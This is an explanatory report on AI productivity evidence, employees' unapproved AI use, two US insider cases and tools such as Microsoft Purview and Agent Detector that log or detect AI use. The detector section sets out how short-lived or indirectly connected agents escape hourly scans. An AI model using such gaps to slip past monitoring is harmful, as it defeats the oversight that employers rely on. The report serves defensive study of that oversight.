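*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and those tasks took 19% longer. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude models. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time,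 and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%.

If an employer had banned AI for these 16 people in early 2025, it would have lost no output and might have gained some. The staff would still have sincerely complained of lost productivity.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 newcomers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no gain. The estimate for the returning group went from 19% slower to 18% faster, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes it as essentially unchanged, perhaps because METR awkwardly wrote the new result as "a speedup of -18%".

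METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the gain, because it had trouble finding people willing to work without AI. More developers declined to take part because they couldn't use AI on half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

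The missing people and tasks likely have the largest gains, so METR thinks the true speedup is higher than its estimates. Programmers who turn down paid work on projects they chose because they would have to do half of it without AI may also turn down a job at a company that bans AI.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. They estimated that AI had tripled the speed of their work and multiplied its value by between 1.4 and 2, depending on how METR asked the question. The value estimate is lower partly because people use AI for tasks that become quick to do but were never important, such as making a neat dashboard for their data. The median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, although METR considers this weak evidence. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely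 to reply. METR checked two of the most extreme claims against published work and found both overstated. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

*Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, which tracks software teams' work. By May 2026 the individual gains had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than the gains. A ban would therefore remove some of these problems as well as some output, and a company that counts only the extra code will overestimate its loss.

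### What AI developers report about their own staff

AI developers, who use the strongest tools most heavily, have published figures on their own employees. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They reported using Claude in about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. More than a quarter of the work they did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, usually because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did.

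The estimates had risen sharply by the following spring. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold.

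Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research as a whole. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula for output that needs two ingredients:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be a half. If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa then varied how easily code can stand in for thinking, writing and running experiments. Over a wide range of assumptions, the factor stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, it fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

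The eightfold figure is the weak point. AI tends to write longer code. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long for the same job, which is Kwa's rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial, the gain drops to about 2. It would also be smaller if much of the new code is barely useful. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the analysis. There is little doubt that the gain is large, but its size depends on assumptions that outsiders can't check.

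Taking AI away from such a workforce might reduce output even more than these figures imply, at least at first. One Anthropic employee had not personally written any code for about five months, and some employees interviewed in 2025 worried that they were losing the skills they would need to work without Claude.

### How many staff ignore the rules

All of these costs depend on staff obeying the ban, and surveys from 2026 suggest that many don't. The companies that paid for the surveys sell related products and gain when employers worry about unapproved AI. None of the surveys is academic or official.

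The highest figure comes from PagerDuty (2026), which sells software for managing IT incidents. It commissioned a survey of 1,250 office professionals at large companies in Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, leaving out IT and technology staff. The headline figure, 66%, is the share who had used AI tools at work that they believed company policy did not allow, according to PagerDuty's press release. Some may have been wrong about the policy. Of those surveyed, 72% thought they understood AI for their jobs better than the team in charge of it, and 53% had been told informally to stop, according to TechRadar's *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability*.

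Zapier, which sells tools for connecting AI to business software, surveyed 1,005 US workers in May 2026. The results appear in Boston 25 News' *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI*, an article that Zapier produced. All of the workers were at companies that already paid for AI tools, yet half had ignored their employer's AI restrictions, and 26% had used a personal device or account to reach a tool that their employer restricted or blocked. Supplying an approved tool therefore does not end the problem. Among those who used personal accounts for work, 53% preferred their own tool's interface, 39% said getting the company's tool was too slow or difficult, and 33% said it did not fit their needs, all of which employers can fix without monitoring anyone.

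Neon Cyber, a browser security company, found that 48.3% of 227 US knowledge workers had knowingly broken an AI policy, according to IT Brew's *Employees know about company AI policies, but break them anyway*. With so few respondents, the margin of error is at least six points either way. Although 63% said their company had a clear policy that they understood, 41.9% would copy work data into an unapproved personal tool "just this once".

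Few of these people seem to expect consequences. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by WalkMe, which sells software that guides staff through workplace applications, in which 78% of executives wanted to discipline employees for unapproved AI use but only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy. The 21% is far below PagerDuty's 53%, perhaps because workers don't think of an informal word from a manager as a warning about policy.

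The surveys measure whether people have ever broken a rule, so someone who did it once counts the same as someone who does it every day. They show that careless insiders commonly break AI rules, but not how much company text goes to unapproved tools. That amount matters more for security, and an employer can measure it only partly with technical detection. The surveys also provide little evidence about malicious insiders, who are few and have reason to lie in a survey.

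### Working under a log

Logging prompts instead of banning AI avoids the loss of output, but it may change how employees work. Meta-analyses of electronic monitoring, such as recording calls and counting keystrokes, have generally found that on average it doesn't improve performance and slightly raises stress. They also suggest that employees accept monitoring more readily when the employer explains it and limits what it collects. Little of that research dealt with AI assistants, so the findings may not apply to logged prompts.

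People now ask AI assistants questions they would once have asked a trusted colleague. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, staff said Claude had become their first stop for such questions. They disagreed about whether to use it outside their own expertise, but some did, and one said it made up for not knowing Git or Linux very well, which are basic tools for many programmers. A colleague would probably soon forget such an admission, but a prompt log keeps a dated record of it that a manager might read before a pay review.

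Staff who fear this can ask fewer questions, which loses some of the tool's benefit, or ask them somewhere else. In Zapier's survey, 43% of those who used personal accounts for work wanted to keep their AI use private from their employer. Those people may not have secrets to steal, but their prompts are missing from the employer's log, which makes it harder for an investigator to tell a nervous employee from a dishonest one.

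Employers can reduce the problem by using the logs only for security and letting only a few investigators open them. These limits are hard to keep because the records are useful for other things, as Samsung SDS found with its own database. Anthropic used data on its staff's Claude Code sessions to study how their work was changing, and found, for example, that Claude was completing about 20 actions in a row without human input, up from 10 six months earlier. This finding harms nobody, but the same data could be used to rank employees.

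### When a ban pays for itself

Suppose an AI developer employs 1,000 researchers who cost it $1 million each a year, and a ban on AI assistants reduces their output by 10%. If their work is worth what they cost, the ban costs $100 million a year, and it saves money only if it prevents more than that in annual losses from theft and leaks.

The size of theft that would justify this loss depends on how much the ban lowers the risk. If the ban cuts the yearly chance of a serious theft from 10% to 5%, which is a generous assumption, it breaks even when a theft would cost the company $2 billion, since 5% of $2 billion is $100 million. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of lost output. If AI multiplies someone's output by U, taking it away cuts their output by a share of 1 − 1/U.

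| Estimate of what AI adds | Output lost under a ban | Cost a year | Theft loss at which the ban breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4%, from Bonabi and colleagues on Italy in 2023 | 6.4% | $64 million | $1.3 billion |
| The assumption above | 10% | $100 million | $2 billion |
| 1.4 times, the low end of METR's survey | 29% | $290 million | $5.7 billion |
| 2 times, the high end of that survey | 50% | $500 million | $10 billion |
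| 2.8 times, Kwa's simplest model | 65% | $650 million | $13 billion |

An AI developer's secrets could be worth several billion dollars, so a ban could be reasonable on these figures. But the assumption that a ban halves the risk is generous, because a ban leaves a thief most of the other routes, as it did at Samsung. If the ban lowers the yearly chance of theft by only one percentage point, every figure in the last column rises fivefold, and the 10% case breaks even at $10 billion.

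Under the same assumptions, allowing approved tools with logging would cost less than a ban. If caution and stress reduce output by 1%, or $10 million a year, and software and reviewers cost another $5 million, the total is $15 million a year. If logging lowers the annual risk of theft by one percentage point, it breaks even when a theft would cause a $1.5 billion loss. The 1% is a guess, but logging would be cheaper even if the true figure were several times higher.

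A ban also saves the cost of the AI. OpenAI says its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices it charges customers. Over 250 working days that comes to $150,000 a year each, or $150 million for 1,000 researchers. A company with those bills that lost only 10% of its output, the $100 million in the example, would save money by banning AI even if nobody stole anything. OpenAI presumably expects to get back more than it spends, which suggests that its own loss from a ban would be well above 10%. Its real costs are also lower than its customer prices.

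An estimate based only on salaries leaves out spending on computing. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on researchers' output raised to the power 0.55 and computing power raised to the power 0.45. Under that formula, a 10% fall in researchers' output slows progress by about 5.6%. If the company also spends $4 billion a year on computing for research, its total research budget is $5 billion, and it loses about $280 million of value a year, nearly three times the estimate based on salaries.

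## Two United States government cases: a careless upload and a deliberate insider

The estimate that logging would pay for itself depended on a guess about how much logs reduce theft. Two American cases from 2025 give some evidence of how records of AI use work in practice. In one, the acting head of CISA put sensitive documents into ChatGPT and set off automated alerts. In the other, a man who had just been fired by a government contractor deleted federal databases and asked an AI tool how to hide it. Prosecutors later quoted his question in the charges.

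### An exception for the acting director

Madhu Gottumukkala joined CISA in May 2025 and led it as acting director. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which at the time blocked ChatGPT for most of its employees. Soon after arriving, Gottumukkala asked the office of CISA's chief information officer for special permission to use ChatGPT, three officials told Politico, which broke the story on 27 January 2026. Four anonymous officials said he put CISA contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT, according to the opening of Politico's report, which ThreatBeat reproduces in *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files*. None of the files was classified, but some were marked "for official use only", a government label for sensitive information not meant for release.

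CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT. The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT* quotes CISA's director of public affairs, Marci McCarthy, who said that he used it "with DHS controls in place" and for a short time. McCarthy said he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. In the quoted parts of her statement, she neither confirms nor denies the uploads.

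One of Politico's sources claimed that Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT and then abused it. Relations at the agency were poor, so anonymous accounts call for some caution. At least half a dozen CISA staff had ended up on leave after Gottumukkala reportedly failed a polygraph (lie detector) test, a description he disputes. The officials and CISA agree that he had an exception but differ over whether he kept within it.

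### What the alerts caught

The uploads triggered several security warnings meant to prevent accidental disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber chief turns to ChatGPT as public AI tools tempt executives*. The warnings almost certainly came from the government's own equipment, since OpenAI gives employers no logs for public ChatGPT. The marking on the documents may have helped, because software can search for a fixed phrase like "for official use only" much more easily than it can judge whether an unmarked page is sensitive. The source code that Samsung's engineers pasted into ChatGPT in 2023 probably had no such label.

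It is less clear how quickly anyone acted on the warnings. The Independent reports that senior DHS officials held an internal review in August. If Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, as CISA says, the review came two to seven weeks after his last use, and longer after any earlier uploads. That is still a short delay for reviewing a log, since Samsung SDS keeps its records so that it can look back over months.

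The warnings did not keep the files inside the government. At least for people with an exception, DHS apparently had a control that recorded an upload but let it through, like the audit setting in Microsoft's product. The most certain harm is that a copy of the documents went to a supplier under terms the government had not negotiated. The Independent notes that text entered into the public version could also reach some of ChatGPT's nearly one billion users, though that would take the same unlikely chain of events as a leak of Samsung's code through the model.

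An early alarm is useful even after an employee has uploaded the text. The employer can stop further uploads, ask the supplier to delete what it has, and check whether the documents reveal anything that needs changing, such as a password. DHS reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government infrastructure, but its findings were unknown when Politico's story appeared.

In a letter of 5 February, Grassley (2026), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, gave Gottumukkala two weeks to supply the findings, a copy and list of every uploaded document, and the records behind the permission. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. DHS could fully meet the request for the documents only if it had logged the uploads or Gottumukkala's account still held them.

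On 27 February, Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reported that Gottumukkala was moving to DHS headquarters and that Nick Andersen, CISA's top cybersecurity official, would replace him. MeriTalk's *Gottumukkala moves to new DHS role, Andersen named acting CISA director* gives Gottumukkala's new title as director of strategic implementation and quotes a senior DHS official praising his "remarkable job in a thankless task". The official's statement did not mention ChatGPT. The move can't be treated as a punishment for the uploads, because the polygraph dispute and other troubles at the agency could also explain it.

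On the reported facts, Gottumukkala was a careless insider, since nobody has suggested that he meant to leak anything. Under CISA's own guidance, his conduct would count as negligence or as an accident depending on what the agency had told him. Grassley asked for any guidance Gottumukkala had received on the scope of his use. In 2026 Samsung made security training a condition of access, whereas CISA granted its exception to someone who had asked for it and was hard to refuse because he headed the agency.

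Exceptions for senior people are also risky because their work includes more sensitive documents than most. Senior people can be awkward to investigate, too. A CISA analyst who saw the alerts would have been looking at the conduct of the person running the agency. DHS could take over the review because it sits above CISA. In a company, an alert about the chief executive would have to go to the board, and the company needs to arrange that in advance.

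### Fifty-six minutes in February

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Court papers call it Company-1, and Sims identifies it as Opexus in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers and had gone to prison. Opexus ran background checks before hiring them and later admitted that the checks had not gone deep enough.

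On 1 February 2025, before Opexus dismissed the brothers, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that handles workplace discrimination. Sohaib looked it up in the EEOC's database, and someone then used it to get into that person's email. Information Age's *Double trouble* gives this as the reason for the dismissals. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, its announcement of Sohaib's conviction, instead says Opexus dismissed them because it had discovered Sohaib's criminal record. The department's account is more authoritative.

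Opexus dismissed both men in an online meeting on 18 February. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the revised list of charges, describes what happened next almost minute by minute, though all times are approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 pm | Opexus dismisses the brothers and disables Sohaib's network connection and Windows account |
| 4:55 pm | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb connects and tells Sohaib that he still has access |
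| 4:56 pm | Muneeb locks other users out of an agency's database and deletes it |
| 4:58 pm | Muneeb deletes a DHS database |
| 4:59 pm | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to remove traces of the deletions |
| 5:14 pm | The brothers talk about a likely police raid |
| 5:44 pm | Muneeb asks an AI tool a second question about removing records |
| 5:52 pm | The deletions end, after about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 pm | Muneeb copies about 1,805 EEOC files from a company laptop to a USB drive |

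Many of the databases held requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public ask for government records, and others held sensitive investigative files. One agency lost its request records from 18 February to 18 March, according to The Record's *Twin brothers arrested hacking deleting FOIA databases*. Three days after the dismissals, someone working with the brothers reinstalled the operating system on both company laptops, which wipes most of the data on a laptop.

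A grand jury indicted the brothers that November, and federal agents arrested them on 3 December 2025. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a case page for victims, records that Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. The wire fraud counts concerned a separate scheme in which he used stolen passwords to get into strangers' airline, hotel and bank accounts. The plea does not cover other charges, including the theft of tax records on at least 450 people. Sims reports that Muneeb has since written from prison to try to withdraw his plea.

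Sohaib went to trial, and on 7 May a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and possessing firearms as a convicted felon, which together carry up to 21 years in prison. The court first set his sentencing for 9 September. The case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but doesn't specify which brother it is for. As of early December, news outlets had not reported a sentence for either brother.

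### Who held the question

The indictment gives the wording of both questions and the minute Muneeb asked each one, so a detailed record existed. It does not name the AI tool or whoever held the record. Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025) also describes the tool as undisclosed.

There are three likely sources for the record of Muneeb's AI conversation. The AI supplier would have had it if Muneeb used an account, and prosecutors can obtain such records with a warrant. Muneeb's own devices may have kept a copy in the browser history or the chat app. The government wants the brothers to forfeit several laptops, phones and external drives, so investigators evidently had equipment to search. Opexus could have recorded the questions only if Muneeb used a company laptop or the company network and Opexus was logging that traffic. He had a company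 laptop that evening and copied files from it at 6:22, but no public account mentions logging of AI use at Opexus.

The company apparently did hold another record of the brothers' plans. CNews' *Братья-хакеры удалили 96 государственных баз данных в отместку за увольнение* (2026), a Russian report based on one in Ars Technica, says that the brothers stayed in the Microsoft Teams meeting after their managers left, and that Teams kept recording and left a transcript on Opexus's servers. That would explain how the indictment can quote them speaking aloud in a private house, though Sims, writing about the same trial, found nothing in the court documents on how investigators got the conversation. If CNews is right, Opexus had the brothers' plan in writing that afternoon, but the record didn't help because nobody was reading it.

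According to the indictment, the brothers deleted event logs as well as databases before the laptops were reinstalled. The AI questions survived, presumably because at least one copy was somewhere Muneeb could not reach or did not think to look. An employer that keeps prompt logs should store them where the staff they cover cannot delete them. This matters most for system administrators, who can usually delete almost anything else.

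The questions help to show intent. A person who deletes a database might blame a mistake, but it is hard to explain asking a minute later how to erase the traces. Prosecutors listed both questions among the acts that made up the conspiracy, which they said included destroying records to obstruct an investigation. They had plenty of other evidence, including the database commands and the recorded conversation, so the AI questions may have made little difference to the result.

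The indictment also states that the brothers used an AI tool when they did not know the database commands they needed. But both questions quoted in the indictment are about clearing logs, and Muneeb had deleted at least two databases before he asked the first. Blocking AI tools at Opexus would therefore not have stopped the deletions.

### Whether faster review would have saved the databases

Suppose Opexus had been logging AI use, the 4:59 question had raised an immediate alert, and a reviewer had cut off Muneeb's access 15 minutes later, at 5:14. If he was deleting databases at a steady pace, about 65 of the 96 would have survived. With an hour's delay, none would have survived. Reviewers would have needed to be on duty late on a Tuesday afternoon and able to disable an account without waiting for approval. At CISA, a review weeks later could still be useful, because the harm from an upload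 does not increase minute by minute.

The question is also ambiguous. Clearing old logs is a normal part of running a database server, so an alert on every such question would produce many false alarms, which tend to make reviewers respond more slowly. This one was alarming only because Opexus had dismissed Muneeb nine minutes earlier. To use AI logs well, a system would have needed the personnel department to report the dismissal immediately.

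If Opexus's security team had known about the dismissal, Muneeb's successful connection at 4:55 and his first deletion a minute later would have been clear warnings, even without the AI question. The company could have saved all 96 databases with almost no effort by disabling his account at 4:50, as it did Sohaib's. Opexus may have thought mainly of Sohaib because only his conviction had come to light. It also missed a chance 17 days before the dismissals, when Sohaib looked up the complainant's password, which only a log of database queries could have revealed.

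Cutting off the account would not have prevented everything, because the EEOC files that Muneeb copied at 6:22 were already on the laptop. Opexus would also have had to lock the machine remotely.

Little suggests that the prospect of a record deterred Muneeb. By 5:14 the brothers expected a raid, yet he still typed the second question half an hour later. People in a rage are hard to deter, and a previous prison sentence for computer crime had not deterred the brothers either.

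### What defence contractors must monitor

The strictest American rules on watching for insiders cover companies that handle classified information. On 20 May 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which supervises those companies, sent industry a letter that clarifies their existing duties without adding new ones. The letter, *ISL 2026-01* (2026), brings together the minimum standards for contractors' insider threat programmes, along with training and other resources to help companies fit a programme to their circumstances. Each contractor must include the programme in its yearly self-inspection, and DCSA will assess whether it complies.

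Those duties date from a 2011 executive order, which followed the WikiLeaks disclosures of military and diplomatic files. They include user activity monitoring, which means recording what each person does on a computer system, but this requirement applies to classified systems. Those systems have no connection to the open internet, so staff normally cannot reach a public chatbot from them. Staff therefore use AI assistants mostly on ordinary office computers, where the employer decides whether to keep logs.

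The monitoring requirement would not have helped in either of the 2025 cases. Gottumukkala's documents were unclassified, and the Akhters' databases were on servers that a dismissed employee could reach through an ordinary remote connection. A contractor that fully complied with the requirement could still have no record of what its staff type into ChatGPT.

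## Microsoft Purview: how records of AI use become insider alerts

Automated warnings caught the uploads at CISA, while Opexus apparently had a transcript of the Akhters' plans that nobody was reading. Many employers buy software that scans such records. Microsoft Purview is a family of data-protection products for organisations that use Microsoft's office software. One of them, Insider Risk Management, scores employees on what they do with files, messages and AI assistants, and raises an alert about anyone whose score gets high enough.

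### Which AI tools Purview covers

Purview covers Microsoft's Copilot assistants, outside AI tools that the employer has connected to Purview, and AI websites that staff open in a browser. Microsoft's list of apps whose prompts Purview can keep includes ChatGPT Enterprise among the connected tools, and the public versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek among the websites. The list does not name Claude, but a company could probably get Purview to cover it by registering it with Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service.

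An organisation with auditing switched on gets records of Copilot use without further setup. Records of outside AI tools, which the employer controls least, cost extra, and Microsoft charges by the number of records it collects. *MC1309841*, a Microsoft notice to administrators, says they can lower the bill by deselecting unused apps, since all supported apps otherwise stay selected for monitoring.

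According to Microsoft, Purview needs an extension in the Edge or Chrome browser on the employee's computer to detect visits to AI websites. It therefore can't detect what staff do on their own phones, a weakness that Samsung's block also had.

### What a record contains

Microsoft's basic audit record of an exchange with an AI assistant lists the user, the time, the app, the AI model, and every file the assistant opened to write its answer, along with each file's sensitivity label (a tag such as "Confidential"). It also shows whether a prompt looked like a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the assistant out of its rules. It includes ID numbers for the prompt and the answer, but not their text.

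Suppose an engineer asks Copilot in Word to summarise a confidential chip design. The record shows that Copilot read the design for that engineer at 10:42, but not what the engineer asked. This is useful against a malicious insider who searches for secrets with an assistant, because one short request can make Copilot read dozens of documents, and the record lists each one. It helps less when someone pastes a secret into the chat, because pasted text has no file name.

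Microsoft explains that Purview stores the text of prompts and answers separately, in a hidden folder in the employee's own mailbox. Employees and administrators can't open the folder directly, but compliance staff can search it. For outside tools, Purview copies the text only if the employer has set up a policy to capture it. If the employer has chosen to keep the text, the copy stays until the retention period ends, even if the employee deletes the Copilot chat.

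### From signals to a score

All of Purview's indicators, the kinds of activity that can count as risky, are off until the employer turns them on. The ready-made AI policy, "Risky AI usage", covers visits to AI websites and sensitive information in prompts to Microsoft's assistants or in the assistants' answers. Microsoft treats an answer that contains sensitive information as risky in its own right, so an employee who asks an innocent question could gain points because Copilot drew on a badly protected file.

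Each policy needs a triggering event as well as an active indicator before Purview starts scoring an employee. The event could be a leaving date sent from the personnel department's system. Until then, Purview may record what the employee does but does not score it. Employers can also make AI use the trigger. Microsoft's *MC1102774* describes an option to start scoring someone after risky or sensitive content turns up in Copilot, a connected AI tool or the web version of another AI app.

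Once a trigger has started the scoring, the number of events in a day affects the score. In Microsoft's example for SharePoint, its file-sharing service, fewer than 10 events a day barely change the score, 10 to 19 tend to produce a low-severity alert, 20 to 29 a medium one, and 30 or more a high one. An employer can choose other thresholds, and Purview will suggest some based on the previous 10 days of staff activity and estimate how many people would exceed them. These estimates help an employer keep alerts to a number its investigators can handle, but they don't show how many of those people are likely to be thieves.

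Purview then raises a score if the employee had a day of activity above their usual level, if an earlier case ended in a finding against them, or if they are senior. It bases seniority partly on how many people report to them and how much sensitive material they handle. It also adds up the ways someone has moved data out over 30 days and compares the total with that of colleagues in similar jobs.

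Senior people get higher scores because a theft by them would do more damage, and Microsoft offers no evidence that they steal more often. Because the score combines how suspicious an action is with how much harm the person could do, investigators shouldn't read it as a probability of guilt. Microsoft lists the factors in the score but not their weights.

Some indicators have nothing to do with data. Purview can scan staff messages for emotional outbursts, bullying and "failure to take criticism", on the theory that unhappy employees are more likely to do harm. Another ready-made policy starts scoring people after a poor performance review or a demotion. The theory is reasonable, since CISA lists grievance as a common motive. But most people who get a bad review never steal anything, and this policy puts them under closer watch when work is already going badly.

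Purview also leaves out some signals an employer might expect it to use. Data loss prevention rules stop or report the movement of sensitive files and text, including pasting into websites. The indicator for severe alerts from these rules counts alerts about email and Microsoft's online file storage, but not those raised on laptops or in Copilot. If a laptop repeatedly stops an employee from pasting secrets into ChatGPT, the indicator does not count those alerts, although the browser extension may still detect the visits.

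The final score determines whether an alert's severity is low, medium or high, and customers cannot change how this is done. Microsoft's *Investigate Insider Risk Management activities* explains that Purview combines everything about one person into a single alert, whose severity can rise if nobody deals with it. Alerts that score 85 or more and meet several other conditions go to the top of the list. An AI agent can also sort the list, and Copilot can write a summary of each alert that includes the person's last working day.

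Purview is better suited to catching slow thefts than fast ones. It imports leaving dates from the personnel system only periodically, and it can take up to 24 hours to show the past activity of someone an administrator has just added. An insider can act sooner than that, as Muneeb Akhter did when he deleted databases within an hour of losing his job.

### Who may see the names

Purview replaces names with pseudonyms by default. This is partly to keep investigators objective, according to Microsoft's *Manage username privacy in insider risk management*. An analyst may be less inclined to excuse a friend or pursue a rival whose name is hidden.

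The software also divides the work among groups of staff. In Microsoft's scheme, administrators write the policies but can't open alerts. Analysts can open alerts but can't use the tool that displays the underlying files and messages. Investigators can do both, auditors see only the log of what the others did, and a fifth group approves requests to record a person's screen. A small company can instead put everyone in a sixth group that has nearly all of these powers. According to Microsoft's documentation, the organisation's most powerful IT administrators can put people in any of the groups, so the division also depends on them.

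A May 2026 change, described in Microsoft's *MC1304292* (2026), lets analysts read the prompts and answers attached to an alert even while names stay hidden. It took effect without any action by the customer. Pseudonyms protect people less here than in a list of downloads, because people reveal who they are in their prompts, for example by asking for help with a reply to a named manager or pasting in an email with their own signature. A colleague could identify many authors from a few lines.

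Employees' names also reappear when an employer sends alerts from Purview to its central security system through Microsoft's programming interface. This export is off by default, but a large company with a security team will often want it. Spreadsheet exports keep the pseudonyms.

The need for a triggering event protects privacy less than it might seem to. An earlier version of Microsoft's guide to alerts, *Investigate insider risk management activities*, describes reports on people who are not under any policy. An investigator who had received a tip could retrieve up to 90 days of one employee's recorded activity, even if nothing had triggered a score. Purview recorded that activity because the employer had switched on the indicators for everyone.

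### How long the records last

According to Microsoft's training material, Purview keeps audit records of Copilot for 180 days by default. It keeps records of outside AI tools for the same period. It deletes unreviewed alerts after 120 days and closed cases 120 days after closure, but open cases never expire. Employers can keep the hidden copies of prompts for as long as they choose, including forever, and former employees' copies stay in an inactive mailbox. Deletion can take up to 16 days to finish, even if the employer chooses to keep the text for only one day.

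CISA cites an estimate that the average insider incident takes 81 days to contain, which is within all these periods. But some incidents take much longer, and an understaffed team will lose its oldest unread alerts just as a slow theft is becoming visible.

### The logs that OpenAI and Anthropic supply

Companies that don't use Purview can get logs from the AI supplier, such as OpenAI's 30-day compliance logs or the data exports that Anthropic's customers can request. Anthropic also offers Enterprise customers an API that lets their own software fetch usage data and conversations.

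Both suppliers' logs are more useful than Purview's basic audit record, which contains no conversation text, but neither shows what else the employee was doing. Purview can link a person's prompts to their file downloads and leaving date. A customer with only a supplier's log has to build that link itself, as Samsung SDS began to do with its database and dashboard. The drawback is that joining these records puts a detailed account of each employee's working life in one system, and anyone who misuses that system or breaks into it can see all of it.

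### Agents that no log records

Purview and the suppliers' logs cover only the AI use that passes through them, and 2026 surveys of shadow AI suggest that a good deal does not. Coding agents make the problem harder because they can contact their models directly from a laptop, without opening a web page that a browser extension could monitor. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's estimate that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI use, but vendors in this market benefit from a low estimate.

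The two researchers built a free program, Agent Detector, that looks for unapproved agents on Windows computers. Their taxonomy sorts agents into nine classes and the traces agents leave into six layers. The traces include running programs, network connections, configuration files, installed products and Windows' history of which programs have run. A commercial product leaves traces in most of these places, but a home-made script of a few dozen lines has no installer and shows up mainly while it is running.

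Behaviour alone is a poor guide, they argue, because every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't AI. A coding agent holds a connection to a remote server and runs commands, but so does the tool programmers use to install software packages. Agent Detector therefore also checks which service the program connects to, using a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services.

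Canale and Soulis tested this with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless programs, running everything five times on one workstation. Two simple rules that looked only at behaviour flagged every harmless twin. Agent Detector flagged none of the twins and found each agent in a majority of the runs. That may mean as few as three runs, so it may have missed some agents in the other two.

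Agent Detector's main weakness is timing. It runs once an hour, and each scan takes about 0.15 seconds. Some AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, and the detector can recognise a connection to them for only one to five minutes. About one scan in three detected an agent that worked on and off. The detector also missed some very short-lived agents and some that reached their model indirectly. If the on-and-off agent worked all day and the scans were independent, eight hourly scans would have about a 96% chance of detecting it at least once (1 − (2/3)⁸). An agent used once for ten minutes would be running during at most one scan.

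The detector's designers also wrote the test, and 12 artificial agents on one machine can't represent thousands of office laptops. Canale and Soulis do not claim to rank detectors, but they do show that an employer can find a good share of unapproved agents without reading anyone's prompts, since the program never looks at content. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge and does not block anything. The notice suits careless insiders, who may not know the rule. The detector also gives an employer a rough check on how complete its logs are. If it finds agents on 400 laptops and the company's logs record agent use by 250 people, at least 150 machines are probably running agents outside the logs.

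### Language models that read the logs

Someone still has to read what the logs do record, and researchers are testing whether language models can do it. Real insider cases are rare and employers seldom share them, so most researchers use CERT, a Carnegie Mellon University collection of simulated workplace logs with invented employees and thefts.

*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) uses a version of CERT with 2,000 employees, 99 of them malicious, and about 80 million log entries covering sign-ins, files, storage devices, email and web visits. One language model turns each group of ten consecutive entries into 17 risk indicators, such as activity at odd hours. A second model uses the indicators, in order, to classify the employee's behaviour as malicious or not. Neither model was trained on examples of insiders.

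Their best version beat the previous leading system of its kind by 11.4 points on the F1 score, a 0-to-100 measure of how well a detector finds real incidents while avoiding false alarms. The older system had found every incident but raised too many false alarms to be practical. Splitting the work into two steps evidently helped. Giving the models an employee's past behaviour for comparison helped the weaker ones but made little difference to the stronger ones.

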